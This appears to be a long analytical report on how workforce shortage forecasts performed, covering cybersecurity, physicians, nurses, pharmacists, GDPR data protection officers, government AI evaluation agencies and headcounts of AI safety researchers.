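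Budgets had stopped getting worse but had not recovered. In the 2025 survey, 36 percent of respondents reported budget cuts, 39 percent hiring freezes and 24 percent layoffs. Asked why their teams lacked skills, 30 percent said they could not find the right people, and 29 percent said they lacked the budget to hire enough staff. Another 10 percent could find suitable people but could not afford them. Only the first answer suggests a shortage in the market sense, and only if the employer was offering the going rate.

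AI skills were the ones respondents' teams most often lacked. Respondents were optimistic about AI, and 73 percent expected it to create more specialised skills in their field. These hopes for their own profession are weak evidence of how many workers employers will want. Reports about the work itself were mixed in a survey of 856 professionals by ISC2 (2026), in which 35 percent spent less time on hands-on work than before, 32 percent spent more and 33 percent reported no change.

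### Scarce specialists and unemployed beginners

Employers reasonably reply that they are short of experienced specialists, and that having many beginners looking for work does not help them. Averages for a whole occupation would hide such a shortage. When GAO interviewed 36 employers of H-1B workers during the slump, many said that applicants for IT jobs had become plentiful, but about two-thirds still had difficulty filling certain engineering and scientific jobs. Several wanted at least two or three years of relevant experience and said that competition left them no time to train anyone. The 36 employers were not a representative group, because another 109 had declined to be interviewed.

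Pay data offer some support for the idea that one specialty can be scarce during a glut. In the private survey that Cooke cites, the pay of IT security specialists rose by 5.5 percent in 2002 while pay in IT as a whole fell. During the earlier boom, pay also rose faster for senior staff. From 1997 to 1999, base salaries in software rose by 6.8 percent a year for managers and 5.1 percent for technical staff, according to figures that the National Research Council obtained from a private survey. With stock options and bonuses included, the increases were 25 percent and 7 percent, but this wider gap partly reflects soaring share prices.

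Recent evidence shows that employers prefer experienced people. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey of 947 people by a security training company, has a chapter on what it calls "Senior Hiring Dominance". Its central conclusion, according to BriefGlance's *Cybersecurity's Real Crisis* (2026), is that teams lack skills more than people. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 35 percent of those who had entered the profession in the past year were between 39 and 49 years old, up from 18 percent two years earlier. Many newcomers evidently come from long careers in IT or elsewhere. However, ISC2 surveys people who have jobs, and only 3 percent of its 2024 respondents were entry-level staff, so we can learn very little from it about beginners who fail to find work.

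Employers may prefer experienced workers even when there are enough of them. A shortage should raise pay and lengthen the time it takes to fill a post, but pay in cybersecurity as a whole shows no sign of one. In 2025, 20 percent of respondents had received no rise in the past year and 57 percent had received a rise of less than 10 percent. These figures combine all levels of experience, so they are evidence against a general shortage but do not rule out a shortage of senior workers. A proper test of the employers' claim would need separate data on pay and time to fill for senior and junior posts.

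If the claim is right, a forecast should count senior and junior workers separately. Suppose employers have 100 senior posts and 20 junior ones, and the field contains 80 experienced people and 60 beginners. A gap model would show a surplus of 20, because there are 140 people for 120 posts, yet 20 senior posts are empty and 40 beginners have no job. Training another 50 graduates would raise the number of unemployed beginners to 90 and fill none of the senior posts for years.

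Companies can also cause such a shortage themselves. A company that trains a beginner bears the cost but may then lose the person to a competitor, so each company would rather hire someone another company has trained. If they all do this during a few lean years, there will be fewer experienced people later, however many students graduate. Paying for supervised first jobs would address that problem more directly than paying for more degrees.

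## Physicians, nurses and pharmacists: forecasts that changed sign

Physicians, nurses and pharmacists need a licence to work in the United States, so forecasters can count them more reliably than cybersecurity workers. The government also pays for much of their training, so it can act on a forecast directly. In 1980 its advisers predicted a large surplus of physicians, and it now predicts a large shortage. It also expected the number of licensed nurses to barely change between 2000 and 2020, but the number grew by about half.

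### The physician surplus of 1980

In the 1960s and early 1970s the federal government responded to a perceived shortage of physicians by expanding medical schools and giving foreign physicians preference in immigration. By 1976 Congress thought the country had enough physicians overall, but too few in some specialties and places. The health department set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee to study the problem. The committee's final report came out in September 1980, according to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*. The forecast below comes from *Physician Manpower* by Jacoby (1981), who had directed the committee's staff office.

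| Year | Supply | Requirements | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 535,750 | 466,000 | 69,750 |
| 2000 | 642,950 | 498,250 | 144,700 |

The committee advised the country to cut medical school enrolment sharply and to admit fewer physicians trained abroad.

To project supply, it took the physicians of 1978, subtracted those who would die or retire, and followed new graduates through residency, the hospital training that comes after medical school. It counted each resident as a third of a physician. For requirements it used a need-based method, which starts from how much illness people will have and how much care experts think they should get. For each condition,

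*physicians required = people needing care × visits a year × share of visits that need a physician / visits one physician handles in a year*

Sixteen panels, one for each specialty studied, estimated these quantities. They began with survey data and settled the rest by consensus. The panel for general internal medicine alone worked through about 400 disease categories.

Small differences in clinical judgement can greatly change the number of physicians a forecast calls for. Suppose a million people need care for some condition. If a panel recommends three visits a year and leaves 20 percent of them to nurses, the remaining 2.4 million visits require 600 physicians at 4,000 visits each. A panel that recommends four visits and leaves 10 percent to nurses needs 900. The committee's actual estimates were open to the same doubt. It calculated that surgical care in seven specialties would require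 about 30,000 surgeons. Fewer than 18,000 would have been enough at the lowest rates of surgery among New England districts, while the highest rates would have required almost 38,000.

Jacoby wrote that because of this uncertainty, any supply between 80 and 120 percent of requirements could count as near balance. The committee used this rule for single specialties. Applied to physicians as a whole, it would have classed the supply forecast for 1990 (115 percent of requirements) as near balance and the forecast for 2000 (129 percent) as a surplus.

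In April 1980, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* had compared this approach with a demand-based model from another part of the health department. That model started from how often people in each age, sex and income group used medical care. If those rates stayed the same, 415,000 physicians would be enough in 1990. If use per person kept growing as it had from 1968 to 1976, 600,000 would be needed, the same number the department expected to have. But visits to doctors' offices had been falling since 1971, so starting the trend in that year instead of 1968 would have produced a much lower projection. The Office added that longer appointments could absorb many of the extra physicians. If physicians spent 14.5 minutes on everything that had taken 10, the difference of 185,000 between the two estimates would disappear.

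### An accurate supply forecast and an unmeasurable surplus

The committee's supply forecast was good. The Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) counted 627,723 active physicians in 1992, close to the number forecast for 2000, and concluded that supply would soon exceed the forecast. But that count appears to include about 99,000 residents as full physicians. Counting each resident as a third of a physician brings the total to roughly 562,000, within 1 percent of a straight line between the committee's figures for 1990 and 2000. The committee had an advantage because most of the physicians of 1990 were already practising or training in 1980.

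It is much harder to say whether the surplus existed, because nobody can count afterwards how many physicians were needed. The Institute's experts could not agree to call the number of physicians a surplus and settled on "abundant". California Healthline's *Physician Surplus* lists four forecasts of the surplus in 2000: 31,000, 73,000, 80,000 and 165,000. At least two of them date from 1995. Nearly everyone who would be practising in 2000 had begun training by then, so the forecasters must have disagreed mainly about how many physicians would be needed. Richard Cooper, who made the lowest forecast, thought the surplus too small to justify cutting training and expected it to shrink steeply after 2010.

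The 1980 forecast was not self-defeating either. According to Health Capital Consultants' *Provider Supply Series*, federal funding for medical education fell afterwards, and so did enrolment. But hospitals still wanted residents and recruited them abroad. The number of foreign-trained residents rose from 12,433 in 1988 to 22,706 in 1993, while the number of American graduates in residency stayed level. The Institute estimated that up to three-quarters of the foreign-born residents would stay in the country.

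### Limits on training, then forecasts of shortage

In 1996 the Institute recommended opening no new medical schools, not enlarging classes at existing ones, and limiting the number of residencies funded by Medicare, the federal insurance for older people. It did so even though it thought the nation would rather have too many physicians than too few. In the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, Congress froze the number of Medicare-funded residencies at its 1996 level. The freeze was still in place two decades later, according to *AAMC updates physician shortage projections*, an American Hospital Association notice about forecasts by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Congress was also trying to save money, so the surplus forecasts were probably not its only reason for the freeze.

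Hospitals could still add residency places at their own expense. The number of residents grew from about 108,000 in 1993–94 to 159,425 in 2023, or 1.3 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent a year before the freeze. Meanwhile, the forecasts changed from surplus to shortage. The shortage forecasts in this table come from the AAMC, which represents medical schools, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that now makes the official projections.

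| Published | Forecaster | Target year | Surplus (+) or shortage (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Advisory committee | 2000 | +144,700 |
| 1990s | Four forecasters | 2000 | +31,000 to +165,000 |
| 2017 | AAMC | 2030 | −40,800 to −104,900 |
| 2019 | AAMC | 2032 | −46,900 to −121,900 |
| 2024 | AAMC | 2036 | −13,500 to −86,000 |
| By early 2025 | HRSA | 2037 | −187,130 |
| December 2025 | HRSA | 2038 | −141,160 |
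| November 2026 | HRSA | 2039 | −208,040 |

None of these shortage forecasts has reached its target year, but they can be compared with one another. The newest, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2026), projects a supply of 1,077,650 full-time-equivalent physicians and a demand for 1,285,690 in 2039, a shortage of about 208,000. For 2036 it implies a shortage of about 197,000, more than twice the top of the AAMC's range. The 2039 shortage is 67,000 larger than the one HRSA's *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), published eleven months earlier, forecast for 2038. The extra year accounts for less than 4,000 of that difference. The rest must come from changes in data or assumptions, and a change of about 5 percent in projected demand would be enough to produce it.

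Retellings of the AAMC's forecast also dropped the lower end of its range. *The State of the Physician Workforce* (Dill, 2023) shows that 13,500 and 86,000 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the projections, and that some scenarios have no shortage for some groups of physicians. The AAMC itself wrote of a shortage of "up to 86,000". By August 2026, *Rural communities bear the brunt of healthcare workforce shortage* (Hughes, 2026) was reporting that the country already faced "a deficit of 86,000 physicians by 2036".

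Physician forecasts changed from surplus to shortage because estimates of how many physicians the country should have rose, not because supply fell. The country had 245 active physicians per 100,000 people in 1992, when most experts saw a surplus, and about 340 in 2023, counting residents in both years. The 1980 committee thought 191 per 100,000 would be enough in 1990, whereas HRSA's projected demand for 2039 works out to about 360. An older population and new treatments explain part of the increase. The difference in method probably explains much of the rest, because HRSA starts from the care people now use, while the committee started from the care its panels thought people should get.

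HRSA also forecasts each profession separately. Its *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) projects a surplus of 329,000 nurse practitioners in 2038. These nurses have advanced training and can do some of a physician's work, and HRSA acknowledges that they may relieve some of the physician shortages. Early results from a model built by the AAMC and the research organisation RAND suggest that moving tasks to other staff could greatly reduce the shortage in primary care, but would help less in other specialties.

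If HRSA is right, the limits on training were a serious mistake that the country cannot quickly undo. In a 2017 notice, the American Hospital Association supported a bill to fund 15,000 more residencies. If a residency lasts four years on average, the bill would add 3,750 physicians a year, and training 208,040 would take 55 years. If HRSA is wrong, a large expansion would recreate the surplus that worried the committee in 1980.

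### How the nurse forecasts worked

Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach (2000) set out to explain why the average age of American registered nurses had risen so much between 1983 and 1998. They used a cohort method, which groups workers by year of birth and follows each group through its working life:

*nurses of a given age = people born in that year × share of that generation drawn to nursing × typical share of them at work at that age*

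In an invented example, 20,000 people born in 1955 worked as nurses at age 25, and 30,000 did at age 45. If 12,000 people born in 1975 are nurses at 25, the method forecasts 18,000 at 45, in 2020. Adding the forecasts for all birth years gives the total workforce.

The method is good at revealing an approaching wave of retirements, which a simple headcount does not show. Buerhaus and colleagues found that fewer young women had chosen nursing over the previous two decades. They forecast that the number of nurses per capita would peak around 2007, and that the workforce in 2020 would be no larger than in 2000 and almost 20 percent below requirements.

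The method has two weaknesses. The forecaster has to assume that people who have not yet reached working age will behave like the latest generation observed. Around 2020, about 44 percent of registered nurses were under 40, so they were under 20 when the forecast appeared. The method also assumes that each generation enters nursing at the same ages as earlier ones. If many people born in 1975 become nurses at 30 instead of 22, a forecast based on the count at 25 will underestimate how many nurses that generation will supply.

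HRSA got similar results with a different model, which started with the number of licensed nurses, added new licences and subtracted departures. In 1996 it expected a shortage to begin in about 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *A Shortage of Registered Nurses* recounts that by July 2002 HRSA had concluded that a 6 percent shortage already existed in 2000 and would reach 29 percent by 2020. The 1996 forecast had therefore missed a shortage only four years away. A later HRSA paper raised the projected shortage for 2020 to just over a million nurses, or 36 percent of demand.

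| | 2000 | 2020, projected by HRSA | 2020, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed registered nurses | 2.70 million | 2.71 million | 4.1 million |
| Working in nursing | 2.25 million | 2.16 million | 3.4 million |
| Full-time equivalents | 1.89 million | 1.81 million | about 2.9 million |
| Demand, in full-time equivalents | 2.00 million | 2.82 million | not observed |

The outcomes in the first two rows come from a national survey summarized by Sherman. The full-time equivalents are estimates that assume part-time work was as common as in 2000. HRSA counted a part-timer as half a nurse, according to Biviano, Tise and colleagues. Using the official count of jobs, which is lower, would give about 2.75 million. Either way, HRSA's supply forecast was more than a third too low. Its demand forecast was much better, since employers were paying for roughly as many nurses as HRSA had predicted they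 would want.

### Why young people came back to nursing

The warnings may have helped to produce this outcome. Demand grew about as forecast and new supply met it, as we would expect if the warnings had worked. *Will the RN Workforce Weather the Retirement of the Baby Boomers?* (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2015) reports that enrolment in nursing schools doubled after the forecasts.

But hospitals were already short of nurses in 2000, so they had reason to act regardless of the forecasts. *New Signs Of A Strengthening U.S. Nurse Labor Market?* (Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach, 2004) attributes the first two years of strong growth to higher wages, high unemployment elsewhere and private campaigns to attract people to the profession. In 2003 much of the growth came from older women and foreign-born nurses, few of whom could have trained because of a forecast made in 2000. If the forecasts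 had an effect, it was most likely through the campaigns, but nobody has separated the campaigns' effect from that of pay.

The forecasters revised their figures as new nurses entered the workforce. Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2007), using data up to 2005, found that the number of people entering nursing in their early to mid-twenties was still at a forty-year low, but many more were starting in their late twenties and early thirties. They still expected a shortage by 2020, though a smaller one. Buerhaus, Auerbach and Staiger (2009), in *The Recent Surge In Nurse Employment*, warned that the recession had eased the shortage only temporarily and that large shortages would follow.

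*Registered Nurse Supply Grows Faster Than Projected Amid Surge In New Entrants* (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2011) reversed the team's earlier forecast. The number of full-time-equivalent nurses aged 23 to 26 had risen by 62 percent between 2002 and 2009. The team had projected a steady decline in the workforce, but now expected it to grow about as fast as the population until 2030 (Vanderbilt University School of Nursing, 2012). They still had to assume that these young nurses would follow the same working lives as their predecessors. By 2015 the gap between the team's supply forecast and HRSA's demand forecast for the next decade had narrowed to 4 percent, or 128,000 nurses (Medical Xpress, 2015).

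Hospitals still complain of a shortage. Semuels (2026), in *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage*, compares 7 million active licences for registered and practical nurses with about 4 million jobs and infers that well over two million licensed nurses are not caring for patients. This estimate is probably too high, because nurse practitioners also hold nursing licences but have a separate job category, and the 2020 survey found 84 percent of licensed registered nurses working in nursing. A survey of 50,044 hospital nurses in New York and Illinois still supports her main point. About a third intended to leave their employer, and more than two-thirds said they had too few colleagues. If nurses leave because of working conditions, training more of them will do little to keep posts filled.

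### Pharmacists

Around 2002, a conference of 24 pharmacy experts predicted that the United States could be short of as many as 157,000 pharmacists by 2020. According to Drug Topics' *Need for R.Ph.s to skyrocket*, they based this figure on the services an ageing population would need. Like the physician committee's forecast, it estimated need, but this time the experts were judging how much of their own profession's work the public ought to receive.

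There were about 196,000 active pharmacists in 2000. HRSA's follow-up study, *The Adequacy of Pharmacist Supply*, projected demand for 289,000 in 2020 if the use of medicines per person grew moderately. At that level of demand, the predicted shortage of 157,000 would have required supply to fall to 132,000, a third below its 2000 level. Such a shortage was very unlikely even if no university had responded to the forecast.

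Universities opened new pharmacy schools, and by the late 2010s graduates faced a weak job market. The country had about 387,000 licensed pharmacists in October 2019, though not all of them were practising. The shortage had begun to ease long before the new schools could have had much effect. Vacancy rates fell from 8 percent or more in the early 2000s to about 5 percent by 2004, before anyone who enrolled because of the 2002 forecast could have finished a four-year professional degree.

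The data on the decline have a gap. Pharmacy organisations had surveyed employers about demand since 1999, but they suspended the resulting index in January 2019 because participation was too inconsistent. They replaced it in September 2020 with a tool that uses artificial intelligence, according to the American College of Clinical Pharmacy.

### What regular revision achieved

In 2000, the nurse forecasters could not have predicted the surge, but by 2011, nine years before the target date, they had corrected the error. The correction was still slow. The number of young nurses began to rise in about 2002, but the forecast made with data up to 2005 did not clearly show the increase. A nursing school that had waited for the revision would have expanded without good guidance for most of the decade. The delay matters more for physicians, because medical school and residency together take at least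 seven years.

Revisions also show how uncertain a forecast is, if readers compare figures for the same year. In 2024 HRSA expected a shortage of 337,970 registered nurses in 2036, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). Its December 2025 forecast gives 204,690 for 2033 and 108,960 for 2038, which implies about 147,000 for 2036. The expected shortage therefore fell by more than half in less than two years. In the year after the 2024 forecast, HRSA's forecast of the physician shortage rose by almost half. Neither revision shows which figure is more accurate, but a plan to train nurses or physicians should still work if the forecast changes that much.

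## Jobs created by law: data protection officers and government AI evaluators

A legislature can create demand for a new occupation on a fixed date, whereas demand for nurses changes gradually as a population ages. The European Union created such demand with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law passed in 2016 and applied from May 2018. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the rules, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator.

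According to the European Data Protection Board's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Many member states had not previously required one, so forecasters had no trend to extend and had to work from the text of the law.

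### The estimate of 28,000 officers

IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, estimated in 2016 that organisations would need at least 28,000 officers. It added up five groups.

| Group | Assumption | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies outside finance | Every company with at least 5,000 staff needs an officer, as do up to half of the large ones in transport, hospitality and professional services, and all the large ones in information and communication | 11,790 |
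| Financial institutions | All need one | 7,226 |
| Life insurers | All need one | 535 |
| American companies | Most of those that had registered under Safe Harbor, a transatlantic data agreement, need one | 4,500 |
| Public bodies | 19 million public employees work in 19,000 agencies of 1,000 people, and five agencies share an officer | about 4,000 |

Without the American companies, the estimate for Europe was about 23,500. Later that year, Pfeifle and Heimes extended the calculation to the rest of the world in *Study*. They doubled the number of American companies to 9,000 and assumed that other countries would need officers in proportion to their trade with the EU. This gave as many as 75,000 posts worldwide, including 7,568 in China.

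The association returned to the question a year after the law took effect. Fennessy (2019), in *Study*, collected figures from regulators in 12 countries, where organisations had registered officers at least 376,306 times. She used the number of businesses in each country to extend these figures to the rest of the European Economic Area, and estimated a total of about 500,000 organisations. The estimate of 28,000 was 94 percent below that total. Fennessy wrote that even the worldwide figure of 75,000 "fell far short of the reality".

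The association had a financial interest in a high forecast, because it sells certificates to privacy professionals and recommended those certificates in the same article. Even so, its forecast was much too low. A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to check the calculation, but it does not show whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

### Why the estimate was so low

To be cautious, the association left out every company with 250 or fewer employees, though it acknowledged that many of them would need an officer too. The legal test depends on what an organisation does with data, so a small clinic or advertising company can meet it. In France, the share of in-house officers working in organisations with fewer than 250 staff rose from 38 percent in 2019 to 54 percent in 2024. These figures come from a labour ministry survey summarized in *La dernière étude du ministère du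 Travail réalisée par l’AFPA* (2024), a press release from AFCDP, the French officers' association.

The assumption that public bodies averaged 1,000 employees was probably just as damaging. The association divided 19 million employees by that average to forecast 19,000 agencies. Public bodies made 18 percent of the registrations in Ireland and 35 percent in Italy. If the lower share applied to all of Europe, 90,000 public bodies had registered an officer. Town councils and schools employ far fewer than 1,000 people, and an assumed average of 100 would have given 190,000 bodies.

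Germany accounts for close to 200,000 of the 500,000 registrations, but much of this demand was not new, because Germany had required officers under a broader rule before the GDPR. Some organisations elsewhere may have appointed an officer without being required to. In 2016, 80 percent of the companies the association surveyed planned to appoint one, and Pfeifle and Heimes thought these companies were being cautious.

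The association called its figure a minimum, and it was correct as a minimum. Forecasters make a similar defence when they call a forecast a projection. But a university deciding how many privacy lawyers to train needs a likely number and a range, and a minimum many times smaller than the actual number provides neither.

### Registrations and full-time work

The number of registrations overstates the number of jobs, partly because the law lets several organisations share an officer or buy the service from an outside firm. In France almost 52,000 organisations had registered by 2019, but fewer than 18,000 people were doing the work. Most also had other duties. The French survey found that 69 percent of officers combined the role with another function in their organisation in 2019, rising to 85 percent in 2024.

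These figures allow a rough conversion for Europe in 2019, assuming that the French ratios held everywhere and that officers who also had another role spent a quarter of their time on data protection.

| What one counts | Number in Europe | Multiple of the 23,500 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a registered officer | 500,000 | 21 |
| Officers | 173,000 | 7 |
| Full-time equivalents | 83,000 | 3.6 |

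If part-time officers spent half their time on the role, the last figure would be about 113,000. *In the DPO's Own Words*, a 2024 survey of 1,120 officers by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, found more full-time work than the French ministry did. Among in-house officers, 42 percent worked only on data protection and a third spent less than half their time on it. Most respondents worked in organisations with more than 50 staff, which may explain the difference. The forecast was too low under any of these assumptions, but most of the apparent twentyfold error comes from comparing officers with registrations.

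The number of registrations can also rise while the number of full-time jobs falls. France had 21,000 officers in the survey's 2019 figures and 34,440 in early 2024. If the respondents were representative, about 6,500 of these officers worked full-time in the role in 2019 and about 5,200 in 2024. The growth came from small organisations that gave the title to someone who already worked there.

Employers filled so many posts within a year mainly by appointing people they already employed. Of the companies surveyed in 2016, four in ten planned to appoint their existing head of privacy, half planned to choose or train another member of staff, and fewer than 10 percent expected to hire or contract an officer from outside. The respondents were already in contact with the association, so their companies were probably better prepared than most. In France, the share of officers from outside law and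 computing rose from 39 to 51 percent between 2019 and 2024.

This adjustment lowers the quality of the work rather than increasing vacancies. In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 38 percent of officers said they lacked the knowledge they needed, and 42 percent worked without any support staff. After 25 regulators examined the role in 2023, the European Data Protection Board listed insufficient resources and training among the problems they found. A count of filled posts would show full compliance and no shortage. If a future law requires every company that uses AI to name a person responsible for testing it, most could comply in the same way while doing very little testing.

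### The European AI Office

A government agency can hire only the AI evaluators it has money to pay, so its budget directly sets demand for them. The clearest comparison of planned and actual hiring comes from the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for the most capable models.

In May 2024 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported more than 100 experts. The Commission has also reported more than 125 staff, including administrative assistants. In 2026 a commissioner told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s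 AI Office* reports. The office therefore reached its planned size, but probably a year or more late.

Only a little over 40 of the office's 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds. The others included lawyers, economists and people promoting AI research and its use in health. Counting the whole office as evaluation staff would overstate the number by a factor of more than three.

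The EU AI Office still struggled to hire as its staffing plans grew. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists more than 100 responsibilities for the office and a plan to recruit 35 people on top of the 125. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 more posts, so that the Commission can enforce more of the law centrally. This change in who enforces the law would expand the office by more than a third, even if the number of AI models and companies stayed the same.

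Fixed-term contracts create further demand because units have to replace the staff who leave. In a call for staff in the safety and compliance units, the European Commission (2026) offered one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years at most. If staff in a 40-person unit stay for four years on average, the unit has to hire 10 people a year to remain the same size. A forecast based only on growth would leave out these replacement hires.

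### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team with many former employees of OpenAI and Google. Its American counterpart is much smaller. The US government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

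Congress gave the American centre $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. The technology policy think tank IFP puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, including a temporary loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes $10 million as about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios roughly agree if Transformer included the loan.

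The American centre also shows how quickly a government can reverse its plans. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told federal agencies to recruit AI specialists faster. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A month later, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those still on probation. Such cuts fall hardest on a new unit, because most of its staff are recent hires. Axios (2025) noted that other agencies had dismissed people and then brought them back.

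Fortune concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". That forecast was wrong too, since the centre survived with a new name, a mandate focused on national security and the same appropriation. But in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

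### Pay, citizenship and posts that do not exist

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that evaluators are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's cost estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and assumes senior researchers will have to be paid more under special pay rules. The centre, like the public schools Folk described, has little freedom to raise pay, so a pay index might not reveal a shortage.

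NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* adds that employees must be US citizens and work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes foreign researchers at American AI companies, but it is unknown how many suitable candidates the centre loses as a result. The page mentions no security clearance, and the centre's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations.

In September 2026, however, the immediate limit on staffing was a lack of vacancies, not pay or citizenship. The same page listed six teams, and none was hiring. An earlier notice, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, had invited experts to join through federal hiring and other routes. Britain's AI Security Institute was still advertising jobs in August, such as *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). By a count of vacancies, the American centre had no shortage, although the government's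 AI Action Plan, which IFP points out is not legally binding, had given it seventeen tasks. Such a count leaves out work that an agency has been assigned but has no money to staff.

### What a bill would pay for

One bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the work would cost.

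IFP's assumptions make it possible to convert these budgets into staff. Each employee costs about $350,000 a year including benefits and support. IFP adds 10 percent for other overheads, and then 10 percent of the result for contracts and 8 percent for computing:

*staff = budget / (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)*

This comes to about $454,000 per person.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
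|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Funds for 2026 including the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for carrying out all the tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's expectation | 220 |

The staff numbers include managers and administrators, who make up about one in eleven to one in seven staff at comparable organisations. The staff numbers would be lower if testing needed more computing power than IFP assumes. IFP wants the centre to grow, and the $84 million is its own estimate of what the centre needs. It estimated that a minimal version would cost $26 million, so the choice of tasks alone changes the estimate more than threefold.

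Extrapolating a trend does not produce any of these budgets. Extending the appropriations of the past three years gives $10 million a year indefinitely. Extending the proposed rise from $15 million to $27 million at the same percentage rate gives about $87 million by 2029. Neither calculation helps predict whether Congress will act.

Stating each possible outcome separately, with its own budget, starting date and probability, is more useful than averaging them. Suppose the centre is equally likely to keep its 33 staff or to grow to 220. The average is about 127, which would be wrong by more than 90 people in both cases, and a training programme built for 127 would be far too large or far too small. It is also useful to include a scenario in which the government cuts the centre.

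The number of jobs a law creates can depend even more on its scope than on its budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress made companies test their own systems. If the law covered ten developers of the largest models and each needed 20 evaluators, it would create 200 full-time jobs. If it covered 10,000 companies that use AI agents, and each assigned one employee to the task for a day a week, it would create 10,000 registered evaluators but only 2,000 full-time equivalents. The privacy association's forecast failed because of this kind of detail, which a forecaster can determine only by reading each version of the bill.

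The first evaluators hired under any new law would have to come from people already working in AI, security or related fields, because students who started a doctorate when the law passed would finish after the initial hiring. Organisations had two years between the passage of the GDPR and the date it applied, and the European AI Office took up to two years to reach its planned size.

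## Forecasts already made of the number of AI safety staff

Most people who align or test AI systems work at companies, universities and nonprofits, and only a small share work for governments. No statistical agency counts them separately, so individual researchers have published their own counts as blog posts. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gave a headcount and a forecast, and three years later McAleese repeated the count and scored his forecast.

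### McAleese's headcount and growth curve

McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. This definition covers many alignment and evaluation staff, and much theoretical research. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had working on AI safety, using staff pages, author lists, LinkedIn and questions to employees.

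The total came to 277 technical researchers. DeepMind and OpenAI had 20 each and Anthropic had 15. The largest entry was "Other", with 80 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. Another 86 people worked on governance, policy and similar subjects. He rounded the two totals to 300 and 100, or 400 in all.

He gave a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers, which he got by adding up the lower bounds for each organisation and then the upper bounds. The true total would reach either end only if nearly every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. But some errors, such as too narrow a definition of safety work, affect many estimates at once, so the wider range may be more realistic.

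For the forecast he needed a history, which nobody had recorded. He took 18 organisations and groups and assumed that each had grown in a straight line from zero in its first year to its size in 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, for example, began in 2016 and had 30 people in this table, so the model gives it 15 in 2019. He added up the organisations for each year since 2000 and fitted an exponential curve:

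*researchers after t years = researchers at the start × (1 + g)^t*

The best fit had the field growing by about 28 percent a year. The chart shows growth from about 200 technical researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028.

The list contained only organisations that still existed in 2022. It omitted any that had closed by then, so it understated the field's earlier size and overstated its growth.

### An error of 22 percent or 1 percent

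In September 2025, McAleese counted about 620 technical staff and 489 others, or roughly 1,100 altogether. His curve had predicted 484 technical staff, so he reported an error of 22 percent.

A reader of the 2022 post could easily have expected 629 researchers after three years by applying 28 percent annual growth to its headline figure of 300. That is almost exactly what McAleese found. The curve gives only 484 because it starts lower. At 28 percent growth, 484 implies a starting point of 231 researchers in 2022, close to the 237 in the table behind the curve. McAleese had raised his headcount after readers sent corrections, but that table still had some of the older figures. The post's conclusion contains another forecast, that 300 researchers would grow to 1,000 by 2030, which implies growth of only 16 percent a year.

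| Reading of the 2022 post | Technical staff expected in 2025 | Error against 620 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 growing steadily to 1,000 by 2030 | 471 | −24% |
| The fitted curve | 484 | −22% |
| 277 growing at 28% | 581 | −6% |
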